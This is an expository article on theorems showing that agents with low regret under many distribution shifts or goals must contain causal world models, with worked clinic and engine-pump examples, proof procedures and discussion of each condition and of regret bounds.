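# Theorems that robust or general agents must learn causal world models

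## The question before 2024 and the concepts it needs

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcome, and that would choose differently if it knew its actions had different consequences. Examples include a firm that sets prices to make a profit, a doctor and a robot. A world model is knowledge of how the agent's surroundings work, detailed enough to predict the effects of an action or a change. Some agents have a world model by design. For example, a chess program that looks ahead has the rules of chess built in and applies them to possible future positions. Other agents, called model-free, learn by trial and error which action to take in which situation, and have no component for prediction.

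For decades, people argued mainly from examples and intuition about whether an agent can be competent across many situations without having learned how its world works. Two theorems have since answered parts of this question. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) covers agents that adapt to changed environments, and *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that achieve many goals. Both theorems concern what any sufficiently capable agent must have learned, however it was built or trained.

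### Two positions

The best-known case for doing without models is *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks built his robots from many simple activities running in parallel, each connected directly to sensors and motors, and rejected the usual design of separate modules that pass each other descriptions of the world. He reported that the robots ran unsupervised in ordinary offices. His slogan was that the world is its own best model. A robot that needs to know whether a chair is in the way can look, while a stored description of the room would have to be kept up to date.

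In the early 2020s several groups trained single model-free systems that handled a wide range of tasks and environments, and Richens and colleagues write that this work largely supported Brooks's view. The approach also had a practical appeal, because accurate models of real systems are very hard to learn and a model's errors limit any agent that plans with it. If model-free training could produce human-level ability, developers could avoid this problem.

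Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect, took the opposite view. In 2018 he argued that human-level AI is impossible without causal reasoning. His view had some support from psychology, since causal reasoning is central to how people think and learn. But the new systems were hard to reconcile with it, because they coped with many tasks even though nobody had built causal reasoning into them.

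Kenneth Li and colleagues found in 2022 that a network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello had formed an internal representation of the board. When they altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to match. A system can therefore acquire something like a world model without being trained to build one, but a single example doesn't prove that every capable agent must.

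### Policies, regret and a change of conditions

A small invented example introduces most of the vocabulary. Half of a clinic's patients sleep badly (X = 1) and half sleep well (X = 0). Headaches (Y = 1) affect 80% of the bad sleepers and 20% of the good sleepers. The doctor can see who has a headache but not who sleeps badly, and must decide whether to prescribe a sleeping pill. The pill is worth +2 to a bad sleeper and −1 to a good sleeper, who gets only the side effects. Not prescribing is worth 0.

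The doctor's policy is the rule that maps what the doctor observes, and any goal or change the doctor is told about, to an action. Among patients with headaches, 80% sleep badly, so a pill is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4 on average. Among patients without headaches, 20% sleep badly, so a pill is worth 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4 on average. The best policy therefore prescribes only to patients with headaches, which yields 0.7 per patient, since half the patients have headaches. A doctor who prescribes to everyone gets 0.5. That doctor's regret, the expected utility lost compared with the best policy, is 0.2.

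Now the clinic starts giving every patient a painkiller that removes headaches before the doctor sees them. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which the agent learned and those in which it must act. The doctor knows about the painkiller but cannot experiment with new prescriptions. What the doctor should do depends on why sleep and headaches went together.

| Why they go together | Bad sleepers after the painkiller | Value of prescribing to everyone | Best policy |
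|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sleep causes headaches (X → Y) | 50% | 0.5 | Prescribe to everyone |
| Headaches cause bad sleep (Y → X) | 20% | −0.4 | Prescribe to nobody |

The painkiller removes everyone's headache, so the old rule prescribes the pill to nobody. If bad sleep causes headaches, the painkiller does not improve anyone's sleep, half the patients still need the pill, and the rule's regret is 0.5. If headaches cause bad sleep, only 20% of patients sleep badly once the headaches are gone, and the old rule is still the best one.

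The doctor cannot tell from the clinic's past records which row of the table applies. Under X → Y, half the patients sleep badly, and headaches follow with probability 0.8 after bad sleep and 0.2 otherwise. Under Y → X, half the patients have headaches, and bad sleep follows with probability 0.8 after a headache and 0.2 otherwise. Either way, 40% of patients have both complaints, 40% have neither, 10% have only bad sleep, and 10% have only headaches, so more records of this kind would not help the doctor decide between the two.

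Pearl's notation distinguishes the two kinds of question. P(X = 1 | Y = 0) is the share of bad sleepers among patients the doctor observes without a headache, and it is 0.2 on either account. P(X = 1 | do(Y = 0)) is the share of bad sleepers after somebody intervenes to remove the headaches, and it is 0.5 on one account and 0.2 on the other. An intervention is an outside change to how a variable gets its value, a process that observation leaves unchanged.

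### Two kinds of world model

The 2024 theorem is about causal models, in the form of a causal Bayesian network. Such a network has two parts. One is a graph whose arrows run from each variable to those it directly affects, with no loops. The other is, for each variable, its probability given its direct causes, which the literature calls its parents. Multiplying these gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

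P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | parents of v₁) × … × P(vₙ | parents of vₙ).

The network is causal if it also gives the right answer after an intervention. To find the effect of forcing a variable to some value, we delete that variable's factor from the product, set the variable to the forced value wherever else it appears, and leave everything else unchanged. In the clinic, if X → Y, the product is P(x) × P(y | x). Forcing Y to 0 deletes the second factor and leaves P(x), which is 0.5 for bad sleepers. If Y → X, the product is P(y) × P(x | y). Forcing Y to 0 now deletes P(y) and leaves P(x | Y = 0), which is 0.2. A single causal model gives the probabilities under every possible intervention, each of which would need its own table without the graph.

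The method assumes that the model includes every common cause of its variables. If stress caused both the bad sleep and the headaches, an arrow between them in either direction would be wrong, and a model that left out stress could give wrong predictions.

The 2025 theorem instead models the world as a controlled Markov process, which suits agents that act step by step. The process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function, which gives the probability p that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. This probability depends only on s and a, not on earlier history. The process has no reward, so it does not specify a goal.

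A machine is either working or broken, and each attempt to repair it when it is broken succeeds with probability 0.7. The probability that at least one of two attempts succeeds is therefore 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. Anyone who knows all the transition probabilities can calculate how likely any plan is to achieve any goal. In this setting, a world model is an estimate of the transition probabilities whose error stays within a stated bound. For example, an estimate of 0.65 for the repair probability has an error of 0.05.

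The two kinds of model contain different information. Richens and colleagues point out that when a state consists of two variables, the transition function almost never determines which of them affects the other at a given moment. Suppose a table gives, for each treatment, the probability of every combination of sleep and headache tomorrow. The table does not determine whether tomorrow's bad sleep will cause tomorrow's headache or the other way round, and the clinic's painkiller problem depends on which it is.

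### What earlier results had settled

Researchers already knew that causal knowledge was enough for adapting decisions to a new setting. The theory of transportability, which Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed from 2011 on, covers when conclusions from one population or setting can be carried over to another. It is used to determine whether partial knowledge of the causal graph and probabilities in the original setting, and of what differs in the new one, is enough to calculate the expected utility of each decision after the change. With a complete causal model and a known change, it always is, and the agent picks the best decision by the kind of calculation in the table above.

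A second result, the causal hierarchy theorem, shows a limit on what passive observation can reveal. Bareinboim and colleagues sort questions into levels. The first level covers what one would observe, and the second covers what would happen under interventions. They prove that for almost all environments, complete answers on the first level do not determine all the answers on the second, and the clinic's records are an example. "Almost all" means that exceptions exist, but an environment drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being one.

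Richens and Everitt give reasons why the hierarchy theorem does not imply that an agent needs a causal model to adapt. The theorem is about answering every causal question, which requires a causal model only because the full set of answers is itself a causal model. An agent that adapts needs only to make good decisions, which takes a much smaller set of facts. Besides observing, agents can also act and see what happens, as the doctor could if the clinic allowed experiments. Finally, the theorem holds only without further assumptions. Some assumptions about the form of the relationship and its random noise make it possible to infer the direction of an arrow from observational data.

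The good regulator theorem is the older result that comes closest to claiming that models are necessary. It comes from cybernetics, the mid-century study of control in machines and organisms. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator whose acts combine with the events in a system to produce outcomes. They counted regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how much they vary, is as low as possible. They concluded that making a model was no longer optional for an engineer, and that a brain, so far as it regulates well and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment.

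To prove this, suppose that in some state of the system the regulator sometimes takes one act and sometimes another, and that the two acts lead to different outcomes. Moving a little probability from one act to the other, in whichever direction makes the two outcomes more unequal in likelihood, lowers the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. (Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit; at 60/40 it is about 0.97.) In an optimal regulator, then, all the acts used in a given state lead to the same outcome. Discarding all but one of them doesn't change the entropy and leaves a function that assigns one act to each state of the system.

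In the theorem, a "model" is just that function, which may assign the same act to every state. For example, if a covered tank's water level stays constant as long as the lid is shut, whatever the weather, then a regulator that always keeps the lid shut is optimal because the outcome never varies. It therefore counts as a model of the weather, even though it contains no information about the weather. The mathematician John Wentworth discussed this weakness in 2021, and both Richens papers cite him on it.

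The theorem also falls short of its title in other ways. It judges a regulator by how low the entropy of its outcomes is, so one that reliably produces the same bad outcome scores as well as one that reliably produces a good one. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, but call these unnecessarily complex. Even when the function is not constant, it specifies only what the regulator does in each state and does not predict what will happen next. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, an online guide to the proof, reports that Conant and Ashby's paper has over 1,700 citations and that people debate whether it proves what its title claims.

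### Why necessity was still open

A causal model is enough for adapting, but something simpler might also be enough. Machine learning systems have inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to generalise in one way rather than another. For example, an image classifier designed to give an object the same label wherever it appears will still work when objects move, without any knowledge of what moved them. Deep networks have many such biases, which might be good enough for practical purposes even though most are hard to state as claims about cause and effect.

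In the clinic example, a doctor who had simply memorised "after the painkiller, prescribe to everyone" would have zero regret in a world where bad sleep causes headaches, without understanding why the rule works. An agent can therefore adapt to a single change by having one lucky rule. A claim that causal models are necessary has to cover agents that do well under so many changes that a separate lucky rule for each is no longer a credible explanation.

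Transportability theory gives necessary and sufficient conditions, but it could not show that agents need causal knowledge. Its conditions are necessary only for a reasoner whose assumptions all take the form of causal knowledge. If one assumes that agents reason this way, one has already assumed that they need causal knowledge, which Richens and Everitt call proof by assumption. The argument would also not settle the dispute, because Brooks's robots and the model-free generalists were interesting as possible examples of agents that reason differently.

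A non-circular proof can assume only that the agent performs well, with regret below some bound under a stated range of conditions, and nothing about how it learns or reasons. The proof must then give a procedure for calculating the world model from the agent's policy. If such a procedure exists, any agent with that policy has the information in the world model, whatever form that information takes inside the agent.

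## The 2024 theorem on agents that adapt to changed environments

The main theorem of Richens and Everitt has this non-circular form. It assumes that an agent makes the best possible choices under a very large family of changes to its environment.

### What the theorem states

Richens and Everitt describe a decision problem with a causal influence diagram, which is a causal Bayesian network with added nodes for the agent's decision D and its utility U. Arrows into D come from the variables the agent observes, and arrows into U come from whatever directly affects the payoff. In the clinic, an arrow runs from headaches to the prescription because the doctor sees the headaches, and arrows run from bad sleep and the prescription to the utility.

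A variable is an ancestor of the utility if a path of arrows leads from it to U. Bad sleep is an ancestor, since a bad sleeper benefits more from a pill. Headaches are also an ancestor because they affect the prescription, which affects the utility, even if they have no effect on the patient's sleep. A patient's shoe size is not an ancestor. The theorem covers only ancestors because no other variable affects how well the agent does.

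The changes in question are local interventions, which remap a variable's values without looking at any other variable. Fixing a variable at one value is a local intervention, and so is flipping it from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0. If the map is f, the new probability of a value v is the sum of the old probabilities of all the values that f sends to v:

P(v | parents; f) = sum of P(v′ | parents) over every v′ with f(v′) = v.

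The clinic's painkiller turns "headache" into "no headache" and leaves "no headache" unchanged, so the probability of "no headache" becomes 1. Richens and Everitt leave out more general interventions because some of them assume something about the causal graph, which is what the theorem aims to recover. For example, making headaches depend on sleep creates a loop if sleep already depends on headaches. Fixing or flipping a variable's value is possible whatever the graph is.

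The theorem also needs mixtures, in which one of several interventions happens at random with stated probabilities. A painkiller that works on 70% of patients is a mixture of do(Y = 0), with weight 0.7, and no change, with weight 0.3. We can produce any probability distribution over the environment by mixing, in the right proportions, interventions that each fix all the variables at one combination of values. The proof also requires hiding some of the agent's observations, which Richens and Everitt count as a local intervention.

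The theorem models the agent as a policy oracle, a function that takes an intervention as input and returns the policy the agent would follow after it. The agent may arrive at that policy by any means, such as reasoning or retraining in the new conditions. Later work uses the same definition, including *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which calls an agent robustly capable if its policy is optimal after every shift.

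Theorem 1 applies to almost all decision problems in which the decision is unmediated and the best policy depends on the environment. In these problems, knowing the optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions is enough to identify the causal graph and the joint probability distribution over all ancestors of the utility.

Identifying something means determining it uniquely from given information, so two environments whose ancestors have different causal models can't share the same full list of optimal policies, apart from the exceptions that "almost all" allows. The set-up also requires that each variable has finitely many values, that the environment's variables include all their common causes, and that whoever computes the model knows the utility function.

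By the theorem, an optimal policy determines all the causal relations among the ancestors, including those between variables that the agent never observes. Richens and Everitt point out that this is surprising, because the policy depends only on how one quantity, the expected utility, responds to each change, so one might expect it to contain only a few causal facts.

### A worked case

An engine overheats on some days (X = 1), and the pump that cools it stops on some days (Y = 1). Heat from the engine can trip the pump, and a stopped pump can overheat the engine, so the direction of causation is not obvious. Suppose X causes Y. The engine overheats on 40% of days, and the pump stops on 70% of those days and 20% of the others.

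An agent earns 1 for correctly guessing whether the pump has stopped and 0 for a wrong guess. It sees neither the engine nor the pump, but before each guess a questioner tells it which intervention applies. The questioner knows what the variables are and how the agent earns its reward, and wants to work out the graph and the probabilities from the agent's guesses.

The questioner first tries to find how often the pump stops when somebody makes the engine overheat, which is do(X = 1). If asked to guess under do(X = 1), the agent says "stopped", and the questioner learns only that the pump stops more than half the time. The questioner therefore describes a mixture in which somebody makes the engine overheat with probability q and otherwise keeps the pump running, which is do(Y = 0). The pump then stops with probability 0.7q. The agent guesses "running" while this is below 0.5 and "stopped"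 once it is above, so it switches at q = 5/7, or about 0.714. The questioner doesn't know the 0.7, but can find the switch by trying different values of q and then calculate 0.5 ÷ (5/7) = 0.7.

Under do(X = 0) the agent guesses "running", and mixing in do(Y = 0) would never change that guess. The questioner therefore mixes in do(Y = 1), under which the correct guess is "stopped". The pump then stops with probability 0.2q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.8q, which falls to 0.5 at q = 0.625. The questioner calculates 1 − 0.5 ÷ 0.625 = 0.2, the probability that the pump stops under do(X = 0).

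The pump stops 70% of the time when somebody makes the engine overheat and 20% of the time when somebody prevents it. Changing X changes Y, so the graph has an arrow from X to Y, and it has no arrow back because it has no loops. The questioner still needs to find how often the engine overheats by itself. Mixing "no intervention" with do(Y = 1) gives a switch at q = 5/6, so the pump stops on 40% of ordinary days. This must be the average of 70% and 20%, weighted by the probability p that the engine overheats, so 0.4 = 0.7p + 0.2(1 − p) and p = 0.4.

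| Mixture | Chance that the pump stops | Agent switches at | Probability recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(X = 1) with weight q, otherwise do(Y = 0) | 0.7q | q = 5/7 | P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1)) = 0.7 |
| do(X = 0) with weight q, otherwise do(Y = 1) | 1 − 0.8q | q = 0.625 | P(Y = 1 given do(X = 0)) = 0.2 |
| No intervention with weight q, otherwise do(Y = 1) | 1 − 0.6q | q = 5/6 | P(Y = 1) = 0.4, hence P(X = 1) = 0.4 |

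The three switch points determine the whole causal model, although the agent only chose between two guesses and never reported a probability. The precision came from the weights. If the questioner had asked only about q = 0.70 and q = 0.75 in the first row, the agent would have guessed "running" and then "stopped", and the questioner would have learned only that the probability lies between 0.667 and 0.714. An exact model requires an agent that is right however finely the questioner varies the weight, so the theorem's premise is very demanding and as precise as its conclusion.

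Suppose instead that Y causes X, with the same records. The pump stops on 40% of days, and the engine overheats on 70% of the days when the pump stops and 20% of the others. As in the clinic, both accounts fit the records equally well. Both give neither problem on 48% of days, both problems on 28%, only an overheated engine on 12%, and only a stopped pump on 12%. But the agent's guesses differ, because making the engine overheat no longer affects the pump. In the first mixture the pump stops with probability 0.4q, which never reaches 0.5, so the agent guesses "running" at every weight.

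The questioner then has to use do(Y = 1) as the other half of the mixture. The switch comes at q = 5/6 under both do(X = 1) and do(X = 0). The pump stops 40% of the time in either case, so there is no arrow from X to Y.

These answers would be the same if the pump and the engine were unrelated, so they don't show that the pump affects the engine. The agent is rewarded only for guesses about the pump and sees neither variable, so in this version the engine is not an ancestor of the utility and the theorem doesn't cover it.

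If the agent can see the engine's temperature gauge, the engine becomes an ancestor because it affects the guess. The questioner can then ask what the agent guesses when the gauge reads hot. Suppose the questioner stops the pump with probability q, and otherwise makes the engine overheat while keeping the pump running. A hot engine with a stopped pump has probability 0.7q, and a hot engine with a running pump has probability 1 − q. The agent's guess switches where these are equal, at q = 10/17, and (1 − q) ÷ q gives 0.7, the chance that a stopped pump overheats the engine. To find the chance that a running pump does, the questioner keeps the pump running with probability q, and otherwise makes the engine overheat with the pump stopped. The guess then switches at q = 5/6, which gives 0.2. The two chances differ, so there is an arrow from Y to X.

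### The proof as a general procedure

The same method works for any decision problem that meets the conditions. Let σ be the intervention whose effects the questioner wants to know.

1. Ask the agent for its decision under σ.
2. Use the utility function to find a state of the environment in which that decision is not the best one, and let σ′ be the intervention that fixes every variable so as to produce this state. The best decision under σ′, called d₂, follows from the utility function without asking the agent.
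3. Mix σ, with weight q, and σ′, with weight 1 − q. Raise q from 0 and find the point q* at which the agent gives up d₂ for another decision, d₃.
4. At q* the two decisions are equally good. Let Δ be the advantage of d₂ over d₃ under σ′, which is known, and let Q be its advantage under σ, which is not. Then q*Q + (1 − q*)Δ = 0, so Q = Δ(1 − 1/q*).

In the first row of the table, Δ is 1 and q* is 5/7, so Q is −0.4. This is the 30% chance that "running" is correct minus the 70% chance that "stopped" is correct.

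The method depends on the expected utility of each decision being linear in q. Two different lines cross at most once, so a decision that the agent has dropped as q rises never becomes the best one again. The online guide *Proof Explained for Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* describes the switch point, q*, as a bridge between the agent and its environment, because one can measure it from behaviour and also write it as a formula in the environment's probabilities. To estimate q*, Richens and Everitt draw values of q at random and count how often the agent still chooses a decision that is best under σ′. The share of such draws approaches q*. Repeatedly halving the interval that contains q* would be quicker, since ten questions would locate it to within a thousandth.

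Their paper gives a simplified proof and a full one, which differ on which decision is best on each side of q*. In the simplified proof, the agent chooses its σ decision below q* and d₂ above it. The engine example shows that this is backwards. When q is small, the pump is almost always running because somebody keeps it running, so the agent guesses "running", which is d₂. The full proof has the order right, and both proofs have the correct formula for q*. The online guide makes the same mistake as the simplified proof.

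To get a probability from the difference in expected utility in step 4, the questioner chooses σ so that the difference depends on only one unknown probability. The proof starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works backwards through their causes. Suppose a blocked filter (W = 1) can make the engine overheat, and the questioner already knows that the pump stops with probability 0.7 if the engine overheats and 0.2 if it doesn't. The questioner then asks about do(W = 1). If the pump stops 60% of the time, then 0.6 = 0.7p + 0.2(1 − p), where p is the probability that a blocked filter makes the engine overheat, so p = 0.8. The proof would next move back to whatever blocks the filter.

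The questioner keeps the number of unknowns at one in two further ways. They fix every variable that isn't on the path under study, so that only the path matters. If a variable on the path has more than two values, they merge some of them. For example, if the engine can be cold, warm or hot, an intervention that leaves "hot" as it is and turns the other two into "cold" leaves one unknown, the probability of "hot". Repeating this for each value gives all the probabilities.

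To find a variable's direct causes, the questioner changes each of the other variables in turn while holding the rest fixed. With the engine held fixed, unblocking the filter doesn't affect the pump, so the filter affects the pump only through the engine and has no arrow to it. The pump's probabilities for every setting of the other variables determine which arrows point to it.

This method covers every variable that can affect the utility other than through the agent's decision. For these variables, the questioner hides all the agent's observations, which is why the theorem allows hiding as an intervention. Other variables matter only because the agent sees them or their effects, as with the engine and its gauge when Y causes X. For these, the questioner leaves one observation visible at a time and otherwise uses the same method.

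The procedure would be impractical for a large system. With 20 two-valued variables, each variable has 2¹⁹ settings of the other 19, so learning all the probabilities this way would take about 10 million switch points. This doesn't affect the theorem, which is about what information the policies contain.

### What each condition excludes

Without the condition that the decision is unmediated, the agent's choice can change what it is trying to predict. Suppose the engine's operators hear the agent's guess and react to it. The pump now has probability a of stopping after the guess "stopped" and probability b of stopping after the guess "running". In the first mixture, the guess "stopped" is right with probability qa and the guess "running" with probability 1 − qb. If the agent switches guesses at q = 5/7, then a + b = 1.4. The switch point is the same whether both probabilities are 0.7, so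 that the guess has no effect, or a is 0.9 and b is 0.5, so that guessing "stopped" makes a stop more likely.

Richens and Everitt write that this condition does little beyond simplifying the proofs, whereas the online guide calls it "pretty major". The example supports the guide as far as the existing proof is concerned, because without the condition a step that had one unknown has two. But Richens and Everitt correctly expected that the theorem could be extended. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves an extension for agents whose actions affect their environment.

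The condition that the best policy depends on the environment rules out cases in which there is nothing to learn. If the sleeping pill were worth +2 to bad sleepers and +1 to good sleepers, the doctor should prescribe it under every intervention, and no mixture of interventions would produce a switch. The covered tank is another such case. Richens and Everitt present their theorem as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem. Much of the added precision comes from this condition, which excludes the trivial regulators that Conant and Ashby's definition allows.

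Knowing the utility function matters because a switch point depends on both what the agent expects and the rewards it could earn. Suppose the agent earns 3 for correctly guessing "stopped" and 1 for correctly guessing "running". It would then switch at q = 5/7 in the first mixture if the pump stopped with probability 0.35. A questioner who wrongly assumed equal rewards would calculate that probability as 0.7.

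In this example the questioner could discover the rewards by asking about a mixture of do(Y = 1) and do(Y = 0), which involves no unknown probabilities. An agent with equal rewards switches when do(Y = 1) has weight 1/2, and an agent with rewards of 3 and 1 switches at 1/4. Richens and colleagues also describe an older theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, in which both utilities and beliefs come from behaviour. If an agent's choices satisfy certain axioms of rationality, there is a unique utility function and a unique set of beliefs that would explain them. Those beliefs may be false, but the model in the 2024 theorem is the true one because the theorem assumes that the agent does well in the actual environment.

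Leaving out a common cause misleads the questioner, as leaving out stress would in the clinic. Suppose a power surge on half of all days both overheats the engine and stops the pump, neither problem happens on other days, and neither causes the other. The questioner doesn't know about surges and asks only about the engine and the pump, this time with an agent whose reward depends on both. Cooling the engine doesn't restart the pump, and restarting the pump doesn't cool the engine, so the questioner finds no arrow between them. The resulting model treats the two problems as independent and predicts both on a quarter of days, when they actually occur together on half.

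Adding the surge to the list of variables solves the problem, and Richens and Everitt note that a list with all the common causes always exists. The agent doesn't have to observe the surge, but it must guess correctly when told that a surge protector is now in place, so the condition concerns which changes the agent can handle.

"Almost all" has the same meaning here as in the causal hierarchy theorem. The exceptions are environments whose probabilities and utilities satisfy some exact polynomial equation. The engine example contains such a coincidence. If somebody reverses the engine's state every day, it overheats on 60% of days, and the pump stops with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5 exactly. The two guesses are then equally good, so the best policy after that intervention is not unique. This does not affect the procedure, which never needs to query that intervention.

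Other exceptions do hide part of the world. Consider a firm that sets its price to maximise revenue minus rent. The rent is an ancestor of the utility, but it reduces profit by the same amount at every price, so no change in the rent or its causes alters the best price. An observer who saw the firm's optimal prices under every possible intervention would learn nothing about the rent. In a table of profits filled with random numbers, such an exact pattern has probability zero, and changing one entry would break it. But people often define profits and rewards as sums, and economics students learn early that fixed costs shouldn't affect prices, so a guarantee for "almost all" cases is less reassuring when people have designed the utility.

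Richens and Everitt illustrate the exceptions with a different case, in which X affects only the variance of the outcome Y. Y follows a bell curve centred on zero, X sets its width, and the utility is D + Y. Changing X changes how much the utility varies but not its average, so the best decision stays the same and the policy can't reveal X. But the theorem already excludes this example. It requires the best policy to depend on the environment, and here the largest D is best whatever Y is.

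A small change fixes this. The agent now chooses whether to take a bet that pays Y, where Y is +1 or −1 with equal chances if X = 0, and +2 or −2 with equal chances if X = 1. The best decision depends on the environment, since the agent should take the bet if somebody fixes Y at 1 and refuse if they fix it at −1. The bet's average payoff is zero for both values of X, so changing X alone makes no difference to an agent that maximises its average payoff. The proof's formula for the probability of X, applied as written, divides zero by zero.

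However, the theorem also allows interventions on Y. If somebody guarantees the bet against losses, every negative Y becomes 0, and the average is 0.5 if X = 0 and 1 if X = 1. When this guarantee is mixed with do(Y = −1), the agent starts taking the bet once the guarantee's probability q reaches 2/3 if X = 0, or 1/2 if X = 1, so its choices reveal the effect of X. A variable that affects only the variance is therefore hidden only from a questioner who cannot change Y. The rent is hidden from every questioner, so it is a better example of what "almost all" excludes.

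### The agent knows which change has occurred

At every step of the procedure, the questioner tells the agent exactly what has changed, using variables that the questioner has chosen. A doctor or a robot usually has to notice changes without being told. The theorem might therefore apply only to agents that receive unusually good information about changes, or the causal knowledge it attributes to the agent might come from that information.

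On the second worry, the statement "somebody makes the engine overheat with probability 0.8 and otherwise keeps the pump running" contains no information about whether heat stops pumps. It makes sense whether overheating stops the pump or a stopped pump causes overheating, because local interventions are defined without reference to the causal graph. The agent guesses "stopped" in the first case and "running" in the second. Since the question is the same in both cases, the difference between the guesses must come from the agent.

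The briefing does supply the list of variables, which limits what the procedure can find. A cause that the questioner hasn't thought of stays out of the model, as the power surge did. The variables may also be too coarse. Suppose the pump stops 90% of the time if a blocked radiator overheats the engine, and 50% of the time if heavy use does. A questioner whose only variable is "the engine overheats" would get a single number, which would depend on the kind of overheating the agent assumed. The theorem avoids this by assuming that the variables are the right ones, but in practice the recovered model depends on the questioner's choice of variables.

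In practice, people do sometimes know what has changed. The clinic's doctor does, and Richens and Everitt give a similar example of a doctor who moves to a ward of treated patients. Their conference slides on the theorem describe a medical assistant trained on data from people who take painkillers when they feel ill. A new user takes painkillers every day because of a prescription for recurring headaches. Once the user mentions the prescription, the assistant should stop treating the painkillers as a sign of a new illness.

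Richens and Everitt also reply more generally that unknown changes are harder to handle than known ones. An agent that does well without a description of the change would do equally well with one, since it could ignore the description. The theorem therefore applies to that agent, and any knowledge agents need for known changes is also needed for unknown ones. They add that the theorem also applies to an agent that works out for itself what has changed and then does well.

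The logic is sound, but the part about ignoring the description applies to no agent with zero regret. An agent that neither receives a description nor works out what has changed must follow one policy in every environment. Under the condition that the best policy depends on the environment, no single policy is always best. The agent with the pump, for instance, would have to give the same guess under do(Y = 1) and do(Y = 0), and one of those guesses would be wrong. So the reply depends on agents that infer the change from what they observe.

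An agent that has to infer the change from evidence often gets that evidence too late. In the version of the clinic example where bad sleep causes headaches, a patient without a headache should get a pill if everybody has had the painkiller, but not on an ordinary day. A doctor who hasn't heard about the painkiller can't tell from the first patient which kind of day it is. After ten patients in a row without headaches, the doctor can be nearly sure that everybody has had it, since such a run would happen on an ordinary day only about once in a thousand times. By then, however, even a doctor with a perfect causal model of sleep and headaches has probably turned away several patients who needed the pill.

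*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) represents distribution shifts as interventions on a causal model. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of an agent that can't see the state of its environment directly and maintains probabilities for the possible states. If the agent knows the shift, it can evaluate a policy directly. If it doesn't, it has to maintain probabilities for combinations of states and possible shifts, and plan under uncertainty about both. This supports the claim that unknown changes demand more of an agent. It also means that an agent that has to discover the change itself can have zero regret only if its observations always show which policy is best before it has to act.

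## Imperfect agents and decisions that change the environment

Theorem 1 requires an agent to make the best choice after every change, which no real agent does. The second theorem of the 2024 paper assumes only that the agent's regret is at most a fixed bound R after every mixture of local interventions.

### How regret blurs the recovered model

Under this weaker assumption, Theorem 2 of Richens and Everitt gives an approximate causal model for almost all decision problems that meet the earlier conditions. The error in each of the model's probabilities has an upper bound that is zero when R is zero and grows in proportion to R while R is small compared with the utility that the best policy earns.

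In the engine example, the pump stops 70% of the time when somebody makes the engine overheat, and the agent earns 1 for a correct guess. Let R be 0.1. If the pump stops with probability P, the guess "stopped" earns P on average and the guess "running" earns 1 − P. These differ by at most 0.1 when P is between 0.45 and 0.55, so the agent may guess either way in that range. In the first mixture P is 0.7q, so the switch can come anywhere between q = 0.643 and q = 0.786, instead of exactly at 0.714. The questioner divides 0.5 by the switch point, so the estimate of the 70% probability can fall anywhere between 0.64 and 0.78.

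The paper's appendix gives the general form. As before, Q is the unknown advantage of one decision over another under the intervention of interest, and Δ is its known advantage in the state that the questioner mixes in. The estimate of Q lies between

(Q − R) ÷ (1 − R/Δ) and (Q + R) ÷ (1 + R/Δ).

In the example Q is −0.4 and Δ is 1, so the limits are −0.56 and −0.27, which correspond to probabilities of 0.78 and 0.64. (A later line of the proof has Δ where Q belongs, but the version above follows from the derivation.) For small R the error in Q is at most about R(1 − Q/Δ), which equals R divided by the true switch point, so a later switch gives a better estimate. The questioner can often make the switch later by mixing in a state where the choice matters a great deal, which makes Δ large.

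The questioner sees only the agent's switch and must infer the true probability from it. If the estimate is 0.7 and the agent has R = 0.1, the questioner can be certain only that the true probability lies between 0.63 and 0.77. If the true value is 0.7 but the agent switched as early or as late as the bound allows, the interval can extend up to 0.86 or down to 0.57, about twice as far from the true value as the estimate is. The questioner must also know R, because an interval calculated from too small an R may not contain the true value.

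Errors build up as the questioner works back to more distant causes. The engine's overheating rate of 40% was calculated from three switch points. With R = 0.1, errors in all three can combine to give any rate from 12% to 65%. With R = 0.01, the range is 37% to 43%. The calculation divides by the difference between the pump's two probabilities, 0.7 and 0.2, so a smaller difference would magnify the errors further. Richens and Everitt prove that, for small R, the error stays proportional to R at every step back, but they give no figure for the total, which depends on the environment. The theorem guarantees a good model only for very good agents. The policy of an agent that flips a coin for every guess about the pump reveals nothing, even though the agent's regret never exceeds 0.5.

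The proof also assumes that the agent gives one definite answer to each question, but the regret bound doesn't guarantee this. An agent with R = 0.1 could answer wrongly one time in ten even when the right answer is certain. The paper's method of locating the switch would fail for this agent, because it counts a value of q only if every decision the agent might take there is best under σ′. To fix this, the questioner can use the agent's more frequent answer, which can be the worse one only if the two decisions differ in expected utility by 2R or less. This roughly doubles the possible error.

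### Links that go missing

If the probabilities are exact, any change in the pump's behaviour when somebody changes the engine proves that there is an arrow from the engine to the pump. When the probabilities are only estimated, an apparent change may be an estimation error, so Richens and Everitt draw an arrow only when the intervals of possible values don't overlap. Every arrow in the recovered graph is then real, but some real arrows may be missing.

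Suppose overheating has only a small effect, and the pump stops with probability 0.60 when the engine is hot and 0.55 when it is cold. With R = 0.1, the estimate of the first probability can fall between 0.55 and 0.67, and the estimate of the second between 0.50 and 0.61. An agent may switch at q = 0.86 in both cases, which makes both estimates 0.58. That agent would guess the same way if heat had no effect on the pump, so the questioner cannot infer the link from its guesses. The questioner could not infer it even from an agent that switched at exactly the right points, because the questioner's intervals for the two probabilities would be 0.54 to 0.66 and 0.50 to 0.61, which overlap.

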